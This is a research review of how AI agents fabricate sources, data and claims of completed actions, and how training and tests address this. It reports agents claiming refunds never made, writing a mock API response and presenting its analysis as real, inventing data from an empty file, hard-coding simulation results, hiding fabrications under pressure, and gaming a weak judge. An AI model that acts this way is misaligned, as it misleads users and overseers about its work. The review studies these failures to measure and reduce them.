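Agents here gave false answers despite explicit errors, in 6% of runs with a locked database and 15% of runs in which the system denied them permission to read a file. This seems to conflict with the zeros in Sethi and colleagues' test, but these tasks were longer and the agents could make ordinary mistakes on the alternative route, which this study's rules also count as fabrication. The paper doesn't report how often the agents were wrong when no tool failed, so it isn't clear how many of the false answers the failures caused.

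The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned only part of the data. In one case the agent received only half of the rows, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is too strong a word for this, since the agent invented nothing and there was no error message to show that rows were missing.

### Claims that an action is complete

An agent can also report an action it never took. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families. After each conversation, software checked whether the company's database was in the correct state. In one failure, an airline agent told a customer that it had refunded $686 to their card, but the database had no record of the refund.

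Of the 1,730 conversations that failed, 616 ended with the agent confidently claiming success. Such conversations made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when somebody can check them, though the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

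Not all 616 claims describe an action the agent invented. Advani identified them mainly from phrases such as "successfully" in the last message, and a conversation counted as a failure if the database ended up in the wrong state for any reason. The total would therefore also include an agent that changed a booking incorrectly and then reported success.

### Made-up data and simulations

Research agents have more opportunity to invent evidence because they write the programs that are supposed to produce it. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks designed to elicit misconduct, then checked the reports and execution records against checklists they had written in advance. They found explicit misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, ranging from one run for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. The 36 include faults other than invented evidence, such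 as treating a correlation as proof of a cause. The researchers didn't measure how well different readers agreed on the labels.

One task required the agent to send interview excerpts to a Claude model through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets programs query its models, and to save the full response. The agent had no key for the API, so it couldn't make the call. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 wrote a mock response, with a message identifier and usage statistics like those in a real one. It then delivered an analysis of the interviews as if the call had worked.

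In another task, Claude had to analyse readings from industrial machines, but the data file contained only column headings. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that weren't in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

The prompt put heavy pressure on the agents by stating that nobody would answer questions and forbidding them to stop or report failure before the report was finished. Yang and colleagues removed this pressure from the three tasks with missing data and reran them. The agents completed the report with synthetic data about as often as before, in 35 of 63 runs compared with 36, but the number of runs in which they hid a fabrication fell from 13 to 2. The pressure seems to have mainly affected whether the agents admitted what they had done.

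This matters because synthetic data is a fabricated source only if the agent presents it as real. An agent that says it used made-up readings to demonstrate a method may have done useless work, but it hasn't misled anyone about the evidence. Yang and colleagues also overstate how common the behaviour was. They write that every model generated data in all the missing-data tasks, but their results show a problem in only 81% of those runs.

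*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and agent software on reproducing the computational results of 30 published physics papers, with three runs of each task. Physicists had already reproduced every paper, so a grading agent could compare the agents' code and data with a working version.

The instructions required output files in a set format and forbade the agents from writing results directly into their code. In several tasks, an agent's simulation crashed or ran too slowly, so the agent filled the files with typed-in values or points from a simple curve. In one quantum physics task, the agent wrote much of the required simulation, but its scripts for the figures bypassed it and calculated the data from exponential formulas with decay rates the agent had typed in. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

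The code is good evidence that the agent did not compute these results as the task required. But Qiu and colleagues don't count such cases, so the study shows that this happens but not how often. They suggest, but did not test, that agents lose track of earlier instructions during a long task. Another possibility is that producing the right files was easier than fixing the physics. The best agent scored 92% for delivering the required material and 21% for the accuracy of its data.

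According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges similar cases in its system card for GPT-5.6, with the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

A number in a research paper can be false even if an AI agent calculated it. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. The instructions required every number in a paper to trace to a log entry. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and failed 114 of the 135 on research integrity, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

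A paper failed if it broke any of the integrity rules, so the 114 failures weren't necessarily all invented studies. *Beyond fabrication* gives typical faults from the judge's reports. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Papers broke the rule against typing results directly into code only 1% of the time.

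Two members of the same study's research team labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They traced 158 to the right result and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. The remaining 53 were the unsupported numbers mentioned earlier, of which 47 were misplaced and six were absent from the agent's files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misplaced.

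Some of these look like ordinary mix-ups. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

This split is weaker evidence against invention than it seems, because the agents' files contain so many numbers. To test their software, the researchers slightly altered the numbers in the papers and searched the files for the altered versions. They found 88% of them. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would have turned up by chance even if the agents had invented them all, which is the number that did. For instance, the "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 in one paper matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent may have copied the wrong line or made the number up.

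That doesn't mean most of the numbers were invented. The baseline's score of 0.9992 measured the same quantity as the claim, so copying is a much likelier explanation than chance. The small discrepancies the judge found also look more like careless reporting than wholesale invention. But the true share of misplaced numbers could be well below 81%.

The two faults need different remedies. For misplaced numbers, the agent could insert values into its paper automatically from labelled result files instead of retyping them. Checking only that a number appears in the files is nearly useless, since this accepted about nine in ten unsupported numbers. *Beyond fabrication* describes a better checker, which compares the words around a number in the agent's paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly attributed. Most of those it could not certify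 were also correct, so a number that fails this check isn't necessarily wrong.

This checker would not reliably catch an agent that invents the result file itself, because the checker treats tables of output as evidence, and the made-up values in *PRBench* were in such tables. To catch an invented file, somebody has to check which program produced it and whether that program did the work the paper describes.

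### Logs and bibliographies as evidence

A failed search leaves some doubt about whether a cited work exists, but an agent's run is much smaller to search. If an agent claims that it called an API, a complete log will show whether it did and what came back. Similarly, the trial record in the New Mexico murder appeal could show whether a witness had testified.

Checking an agent's work against a log is reliable only if the agent can't write the log. The instructions told Qwen3.5 to save the API's response to a file, and it saved a mock response there. A reader who checked only the saved files could take the mock response for a real one, but the record of the agent's commands shows that no real call succeeded. A fake file is in this sense more convincing than a fake reference, because someone who checks whether the file exists will find it.

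An incomplete log can leave a case unresolved, as with the six missing numbers, and even an accurate log doesn't guarantee an accurate report. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate agent that lost access to one high-resolution data set and used another instead. The agent logged the substitution correctly, but the switch changed the set of simulations it was analysing and therefore what the result meant. A reader would have learned this only by going through the log.

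Logs make it practical to check an agent's work before anyone relies on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five cases in which an agent working under another agent hallucinated or misrepresented results. The supervising agent, which had been told to double-check the work, caught all five before the final draft.

### What the agent had in front of it

A log can also show what information the agent had when it made a false claim. This is the main reason some of these cases are better evidence of dishonesty than an invented reference. A model that makes up a title may have no view about whether the paper exists. Qwen3.5, by contrast, had no API key and had written the supposed response itself, so its own recent work contained enough information to show that the claim was false.

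Sethi and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation for their results. They argue that models fabricate mostly when they have to infer a failure that "nothing in its input declares", and that they report failures honestly when the tool flags them. This fits the revenue example well, since the agent received valid-looking rows and no warning. It fits redacted values less well, because "[REDACTED]" clearly marks the value as missing. It doesn't fit the mock response or the typed-in physics results, because the agent created the substitute itself.

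Another experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, which added an instruction to report unavailable data and never fabricate a value, helps to separate the two kinds of case. False answers fell from 15% to 6% when the system had denied permission to read a file, but stayed essentially the same, going from 38% to 40%, when the tool had returned partial data. An instruction to be honest can help only if the agent has noticed that something is wrong. The false answers it prevented are therefore more troubling, because the agents could evidently have reported the problem without it.

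Those agents may still have been careless rather than deceptive. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. If most false answers came from a deliberate plan to mislead, removing that reasoning should have reduced them or made no difference.

The agents in *SciIntegrity-Bench* were under pressure to finish and forbidden to report failure, which partly excuses them. Most of the concealment disappeared when the researchers removed that pressure, which supports the view that the agents hid what they had done because they were following instructions. But the instructions didn't tell them to claim that an API had responded or that a file contained 2,400 rows. An employee who forged the response under the same orders would still have lied about the evidence, even if the orders excused finishing the report.

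The comparison with an employee assumes that the agent still considered the response fake when it wrote the report. Programmers routinely write mock responses to test their code, and an agent might create one as a placeholder, then treat it as real many steps later. The final claim would then not meet the strict definition of dishonesty, which requires a claim to conflict with the agent's judgement when the agent makes it. Researchers could test this by examining the agent's reasoning as it writes the report, or by asking it at that point where the file came from. Until then, the mock response is strong evidence that the agent misrepresented its work, and good but incomplete evidence that it lied.

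## Which changes to training and generation reduce invented sources?

The surest way to prevent invented references is to make the model choose from documents it has already found instead of writing references itself. Every source it cites then exists, although it may choose the wrong one or misreport its contents. Training models to admit ignorance reduces wrong answers to factual questions, but researchers haven't yet tested it on requests for references. Rewarding well-supported citations improves sourcing in general, but the penalty for an invented source is little or no greater than for an irrelevant one.

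### More knowledge and more admissions of ignorance

Larger models usually recall more real references, so the problem should shrink somewhat as models improve, but knowledge alone is unlikely to solve it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had models discuss research questions over three turns and cite sources for their claims. The questions came from papers published up to 2023, which the models had probably seen in training. Without web search, 38.6% of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 still came with a faulty reference. Training also cannot teach a model about papers published after the training ends. Changing the model's internals directly has shown less promise, since suppressing neurons gave Chen and colleagues only small and mixed gains.

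Abstention training teaches a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know enough. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the reward used in one method, TruthRL: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a set value r for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of 2p − 1. Abstaining therefore has a higher reward whenever p is below (1 + r)/2, which is 50% if r is 0 and 65% if r is 0.3.

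This kind of reward should suit references if the grader looks them up, because a guessed title is far less likely to be right than either threshold requires.

Training that leads models to abstain greatly reduces wrong answers to factual questions, but it also reduces correct ones. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), with r at 0.3, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model replied "I don't know" to 41.0% of questions and answered 48.7% correctly. If it had hardly ever abstained before, it must have got about two thirds right, so nearly half of its abstentions replaced correct answers. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. A different reward, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), led Qwen3-8B to abstain on 55.2% of one set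 of questions and 27.5% of another, and accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

This kind of reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain too often. The software samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores best. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap", in which the model abstains so much that it stops becoming more accurate. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same score and the model learns nothing from that group. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of this collapse into abstention and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends.

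None of these experiments tested references, so it is unclear how far the gains would carry over to them. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a model already does occasionally. Rewarding abstention didn't help Qwen or Granite on open-ended questions, because the models answered "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. Requests for references are also open-ended, and Naboulsi found that open models almost never abstained outright, even when told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Invented citations fell with that prompt, probably because the models left citations out without saying that they had none.

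A model also has to decline the right requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 still invented references despite declining so often. In a separate test by Fan and colleagues, models declined more readily when asked about made-up papers than about real ones with fewer than 50 citations. The researchers suggest that knowing a little about an obscure paper encourages a model to guess.

R-Tuning, a milder method, might suit references better. It trains a model to answer and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model answered that question correctly before the training. A reference marked "I am unsure" would still give the reader something to look up, without presenting a guess as a known source.

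### Choosing a source instead of writing one

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AttriCite*, built a system that cannot output an invented reference. The model receives a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed and must find the paper originally cited. It can take up to five actions, such as searching the academic index Semantic Scholar, reading a paper or making its final selection. It can select only a paper that its searches have returned. Its output is the identity of an indexed record, so it cannot make up a title or garble a list of authors.

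The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in this setting on only 350 passages, with a reward of 1 if the selected paper matched the original citation and 0 otherwise. On 299 passages from 2025 publications, its share of correct selections rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training.

The restriction on the output, not the reward, prevents invention. The untrained model worked under the same restriction, so the 10-point gain came entirely from choosing the right real paper more often. Most of the remaining errors are search failures. In 31.9% of attempts the trained model never found the cited paper, and in another 8.4% it found the paper but didn't select it. For example, one passage credited FlashAttention with saving memory and cited FlashAttention-2, but the model chose the original FlashAttention paper in all three runs.

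The reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong selection and no selection both earn 0. A model with no good candidate loses nothing by choosing a poor one. In ordinary use, the model would then cite a real source that does not support the claim instead of inventing one.

Matching the original citation is an imperfect test of whether a source supports the claim. When Choi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the passages, they found a plausible alternative source for 15, so some selections counted as wrong may be good ones. They also judged that only 68 of the original citations directly supported the passage. The passages were also easier than many real ones, because the researchers kept only those for which a simple search could find the cited paper.

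Ordinary web search applies the same idea less strictly, since the model sees real documents but still writes the citation itself. Fan and colleagues measured separately whether each reference was faulty, meaning that it didn't exist or had wrong details, and whether it supported the claim. The table combines their figures for research questions to show the outcome for each claim.

| Model | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Sound reference, supported claim |
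|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search cut faulty references by more than three quarters for both models. It also halved the share of misgrounded citations for Opus 4.5, but left it almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. The share of supported claims rose by at least as much as the share of faulty references fell, so invented references did not simply turn into misgrounded ones. But with search, misgrounded citations make up most of the remaining failures, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for Opus 4.5.

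One of these misgrounded claims was that SimpleQA, a real test of factual knowledge, includes time-sensitive questions. According to the SimpleQA paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

Fan and colleagues think the research questions were especially hard because the models could not open PDF files from search results and so often cited papers without reading them in full. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which may explain some of the gap between them. The AI judge that produced these labels agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on references but only 88% on support, so the middle column is less certain than the first.

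### Rewards for citations

A developer can also leave the model free to write citations but reward good ones during training. How well this discourages invention depends on the reward formula. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions whose short answers take several steps to find. A language model first broke each question into separate factual statements, about ten on average. A statement counted in the agent's favour only if the agent named the people or things involved, the pages it cited supported the statement, and the statement connected to the final answer.

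The total reward was

R = 0.7 × A + 0.3 × A × C

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is the share of statements that counted, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. A correct answer with the best citations therefore earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever it cites.

To judge support, the software gathers the text the agent saw from each cited address. An invented address has no such text, so it adds nothing to C. A correct answer that cites only invented addresses still scores 0.7, and adding one invented address to a list of good ones usually doesn't lower the score. The formula therefore removes the benefit of inventing a source but rarely penalises it.

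Even so, the citation reward improved the evidence the agent cited. Before reinforcement learning, the pages cited by the larger, 30-billion-parameter agent supported on average 6.2 of about ten statements, on questions that all its versions solved. Training with a reward for correct answers alone lowered this to 5.3, while the combined reward raised it to 6.6. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, was also higher with the combined reward, at 24.8% compared with 18.9%.

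Zhang and colleagues changed the reward but kept the starting model and training questions the same, which comes close to a direct test of whether training incentives lead models to invent sources. They showed that rewarding only the answer can make the sourcing worse. But they measured how well sources supported claims and did not count invented addresses, so the result doesn't show that the choice of reward causes or prevents invention.

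This reward can also miss misgrounded citations. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong claim doesn't lower the reward if another cited page supports that claim. Increasing the weight on citations isn't an easy fix, because accuracy fell on all four benchmarks when the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 0.5 in a smaller agent. Accuracy fell further when they also rewarded good citations on wrong answers.

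The reward in Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, checks citations claim by claim. They trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to write research reports in which each citation gives the identifier of a passage the agent has retrieved. The citation reward is

0.6 × support score + 0.4 × format score

The support score is an average over all the claims in the report. For each claim, it combines how fully the cited passage supports the claim with whether the passage is relevant. The format score is proportional to the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage, and it also depends on how many sources the report cites and how evenly it spreads them.

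The citation reward is a fifth of the total reward. Half depends on the report's content, and the rest is for using the search tools and following the required layout. The layout part includes 0.04 simply for containing citations.

The table shows what a report would earn for its citations under this formula if it made ten factual claims, each with its own citation, and did everything else perfectly. For the report with no citations, the format score is assumed to be zero, as in *DR Tulu* (2025), the project from which Zhu and colleagues adapted their reward.

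| Citations in the report | Citation reward (maximum 0.2) | For containing citations (maximum 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten support their claims | 0.200 | 0.04 |
| One supports its claim only partly | 0.196 | 0.04 |
| One is real but irrelevant | 0.188 | 0.04 |
| One is missing | 0.188 | 0.04 |
| One is invented | 0.180 | 0.04 |
| All ten are missing | 0 | 0 |
| All ten are invented | 0 | 0.04 |

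The penalty for inventing one source is 0.020, compared with 0.012 for leaving the claim without a citation. Invention is rightly penalized more, but the difference is tiny, and an irrelevant real source gets the same penalty as no source. A model that can't find good evidence would score best by citing a passage that partly fits. If it has no sources at all, it scores slightly higher by inventing ten citations than by giving none. Such cases should be rare for an agent with working search tools, but the last row of the table shows how easily a formula can reward looking well sourced even when it was designed not to.

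During reinforcement learning, the agent's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 83.9% to 91.5%, and its citation recall rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. Precision is roughly how often the citations support their claims, and recall is the share of claims that have support. The gains reflect the whole reward, so it isn't clear how much the citation part contributed. The results also don't distinguish citations with invented identifiers from citations to irrelevant passages. Invented identifiers are easier to fix, because software can compare each one with the list of retrieved passages and delete those that don't match before anyone reads the report.

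### Fetching the record instead of recalling it

Once a model has identified a paper, it can look up the bibliographic details instead of writing them from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a tool that takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the details from publishers' and libraries' records, without using a language model to write them. In the main version, the model wrote an entry with the help of web search, software fetched the record, and the model then corrected its entry to match the record.

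The share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of entries with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The correction step introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. The tool worked less well when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it themselves while searching. Their combined accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, and 4.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

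Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating searching from correcting works better. That may be true, but their comparison doesn't seem fair. In the version that did better, the software looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, whereas models that called the tool themselves had to find the identifier first. The researchers also built part of their answer key with clibib, which probably makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

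Every prompt in the benchmark named a real paper, so the results cover metadata errors, not invented works. Even before the correction, only 1.8% of the fields were made up, while 10.1% were missing. When the models called the tool themselves, the tool fixed 49% of the missing fields but only 18% of the made-up ones and 15% of those taken from another paper.

The main version could do harm when a reference is wholly invented. If the lookup finds nothing, the software keeps the model's original entry, so an invented paper would pass through unchanged. Deleting every entry that fails the lookup would also delete some real papers, because about 11% of the models' lookups for real papers failed. A warning that the software couldn't confirm the reference would be safer.

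The lookup might also find a different, real paper with a similar title. The software accepts a match if the titles share at least 30% of their distinct words, ignoring very common ones. GPT-4.1's invented "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" shares half of its words with the real "Generative adversarial nets", so the software would accept the real paper. The model is then supposed to detect that the titles describe different works. If it doesn't, it will replace the invented review with correct details of a paper that isn't a review. Using the urlhealth program to replace a dead link carries a similar risk.

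### Training models to report their own shortcuts

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method in which the model answers as usual, then writes a "confession" listing the requirements for a good answer and reporting whether its own answer met them. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated keeps the reward for its answer and can earn another by admitting what it did.

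They expect training to favor honest confessions because confessing honestly is usually easier than lying convincingly. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one still gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. A judge can easily confirm a fault once the model has pointed it out.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. On tests unlike the training tasks, training generally made the model more likely to admit that bad behaviour had broken a requirement, although on one test it appeared to make the model less likely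 to do so.

Barak and colleagues give no figures for invented references, but they found that models confess less reliably when a failure comes from confusion than when it is intentional. Many invented references seem closer to confusion. Confessions would probably work well in cases such as o1-preview's brownie links, where the model's reasoning had already noted the problem. They would help less with the operations research book that GPT-4 consistently attributed to the same two authors.

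The judge normally has no answer key, but it could use an existence check to verify a confession about a source. However, a confession comes after the answer, so the invented source stays in the text, and the reader benefits only if the developer displays the confession or uses it to trigger a correction. Sethi and colleagues' "retrieval_status" line is more direct because it comes before the answer.

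### Which remedies are specific to sources

Abstention training and confessions are general remedies that would apply in the same way to a wrong birthday or a failed programming task. Neither requires checking a source against an outside record, and they are the only options in this section available to a model that has to answer from memory.

The other remedies rely on each paper having an identifier and a public record. Software can use these to restrict a model to indexed works or to copy citation details from a catalogue. These methods can nearly eliminate invented works, but they do much less about misgrounded citations, where a real source does not support the claim, because most claims about what a paper found have no such record.

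The citation rewards barely distinguish invented sources from other faulty citations. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, an invented page and an irrelevant one both add nothing to the reward. Zhu and colleagues' formula penalises invention separately, but in the ten-claim example the extra penalty is only 0.008 out of a total reward of 1.

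## How should tests of AI models count invented sources?

A test should count invented sources separately from wrong answers, because a model can score higher on accuracy while inventing more references. The headline figures from the main knowledge benchmark and from recent system cards don't show invented references separately. A test should also report how often its checker is wrong, since a poor checker can make the measured rate of invention many times too high.

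### How an accuracy score hides the problem

Suppose a test gives two models the same 100 factual questions and requires a reference for each answer. Model A answers all 100, gets 90 right and invents 20 of its references. Model B answers 85, gets them all right with real references, and says it doesn't know the other 15. Model A scores higher on accuracy, with 90 correct answers to Model B's 85.

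Someone who needs to check the answers is better off with B, which gives 85 correct claims with real sources. A gives 80 if all ten of its wrong claims are among the 20 with invented references, and only 70 if none are. B's user also knows which 15 questions are still open.

B could still be the worse model. Its references exist, but if 30 of them are irrelevant to the claims, only 55 of its answers are supported. Adding a count of invented references to the accuracy score would not reveal this.

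### What to report separately

| Measure | What to count | Out of | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | References to works that don't exist | All references given | Catalogues, web search and some checking by hand |
| Metadata | Wrong authors, years, venues or identifiers | References to real works | The official record of each work |
| Support | Works that do not back the claim | References to real works | The text of each work |
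| Abstention | Questions declined, and claims given with an admission that the model has no source | All requests | The answers |
| Opening | Works the model cited without opening them | References to real works | A log of the model's searches and page requests |

If a test combined invented papers and errors such as wrong years into one score, its designers would have to decide how many wrong years are as bad as one invented paper. A model could also improve its score by getting more dates right while inventing just as many papers.

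The denominator matters as much as the count. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of invention roughly doubles if one leaves out the requests it declined. Similarly, Aigazine reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lists errors in 0.8% of the model's claims but a major error in 5.8% of its responses.

Whether the model opened a source is the hardest of the five for an outsider to check. A model may cite a real, relevant paper from memory or from a line in its search results, and the answer will look the same as if it had read the paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release execution traces (records of what the system did at each step) or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Outsiders therefore cannot check what most of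 these systems opened.

Tests can more easily separate whether a source exists from whether its metadata is correct. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) provides a test set for citation checkers, which uses 12 detailed error codes instead of just "real" or "fake". The set contains 2,450 synthetic citations based on real bibliographies and 957 citations from rejected conference papers. Most of the 957 come from 647 submissions that the AI conference ICLR 2026 rejected for fabricated references.

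### Making a wrong guess cost something

Under ordinary grading, a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a rule that sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

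If the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 30% confident has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

The paper recommends stating the threshold in each question's instructions, as some school exams do, and building the rule into benchmarks that developers already care about. A tester can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises.

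With t at 0.75, model A scores 90 − 10 × 3 = 60 and model B scores 85. B scores higher than A at any threshold above one third. But A loses points only for its ten wrong claims, not for its 20 invented references. A model C that got 90 answers right, declined the other ten and also invented 20 references would score 90 at every threshold and beat B.

To penalise invented references, the tester would have to apply the rule to each reference as well as each claim. A real, supporting reference would earn a point, an invented one would incur the penalty, and admitting to having no source would score zero. A model that was 30% sure of a title would do better to leave it out. This works only if the grader looks up the references. The paper notes that language models, which grade four of the ten benchmarks it reviews, may sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

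### How reliable is the checker?

Naboulsi's study shows that citation checkers are hard to validate. Software first looked up each citation in five databases, then an AI judge with web search examined those the databases had not confirmed. On 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand, the database lookup alone matched 46% of the labels. It couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works the databases don't cover. Adding the judge raised agreement to 96%.

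Because 88% of the citations in the sample were real, a checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%. The sample had only 50 citations, so the difference between that score and the reported figure could be chance.

Naboulsi then labelled a harder sample of 150 citations, with more fabrications. The full procedure scored 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". It caught 78% of the fabrications. Of the 60 citations the judge called fabricated, 48 actually were.

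The harder sample also exposed a flaw in the design. The judge had skipped every citation that the databases marked as real, but only 12 of the 20 such citations in the sample were real. Naboulsi had the judge examine 6,852 of the skipped citations, which more than doubled the estimated gap between asking for citations and asking for a long answer.

The judge's verdicts also drifted during the run. It called 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the last 7,980. The mix of models, prompts and questions hardly changed, so the judge's behavior must have changed. During the middle period it made no recorded effort to verify 12.9% of the citations, up from 1.6%. Its effort later recovered, but its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

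When Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 500 citations with the same prompts, about one verdict in six changed. This drift didn't clearly differ between prompts or stages of training, so the study's comparisons are more reliable than its absolute rates. Other testers could detect drift by including a fixed set of verified references in the run and checking whether the verdicts on them change.

Naboulsi had also planned to count misgrounded citations in the study, but the judge never used that label, so the reported rates cover only invented works. Naboulsi alone labelled citations by hand, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

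### General models flag real references

A tester might ask a leading model whether each reference is real. Shi and colleagues tried this for CiteAudit, using 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts and 467 faulty ones. They also built an artificial test with 3,586 genuine references from clean bibliographic records and 2,500 altered or invented ones. Their own system searches the web, compares each field with what it finds, and checks scholarly databases if the result is unclear.

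| Checker | Faulty references caught, real manuscripts | Genuine references flagged, real manuscripts | Genuine references flagged, artificial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 95% | 5% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the artificial test and nearly half of those from real manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a larger share of genuine references in the artificial test than in the real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two tests give consistent results, but they statistically compared only how many faulty references GPTZero caught. The false alarm rates were not consistent, so a checker's record on artificial errors is a poor guide to how it will treat real bibliographies. Shi and colleagues also found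 that commercial models do not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of the false alarms.

The same caution applies to law. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but they planted the errors themselves.

False alarms matter most when invented references are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 references are faulty. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.2 would catch 78 of them and flag about 4,700 genuine ones, so the tester would report a rate of 48% instead of 1%. CiteAudit's system would catch 95 and flag about 510 genuine ones, so the reported rate would be 6%.

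A tester who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For CiteAudit's system, a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 5%. But if the false-alarm rate had risen unnoticed from 5% to 8%, the true rate would be only about 2%, so the correction is reliable only if the validation is up to date.

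CiteAudit's developers tested their own system on their own benchmark, and the results they report have changed. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported that the system caught all 467 faulty references and flagged 100 genuine ones. The current version of the paper puts those figures at 444 and 149. Because CiteAudit counts metadata errors as fakes, even a perfect score would not show how many works were invented.

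### Finding which agent made the error

Deep research systems often divide the work among several AI agents. Some search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. A test of the final report can show that a citation is bad but not which agent to fix. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying that agent.

Their software compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received. It asks the following questions in order and stops at the first failure:

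1. Does the material support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
2. Does the part of the material that has citations support it? If not, the agent relied on uncited information.
3. Did the agent attach any citation to the sentence? If not, the output is uncited.
4. Do the attached citations cover everything the sentence needs? If not, they are insufficient.

When a sentence in the final report is faulty, the software first checks the agent that wrote it. If it finds no error there, it checks the agent that supplied the supporting text, and keeps working backwards until it finds an error or reaches the original document.

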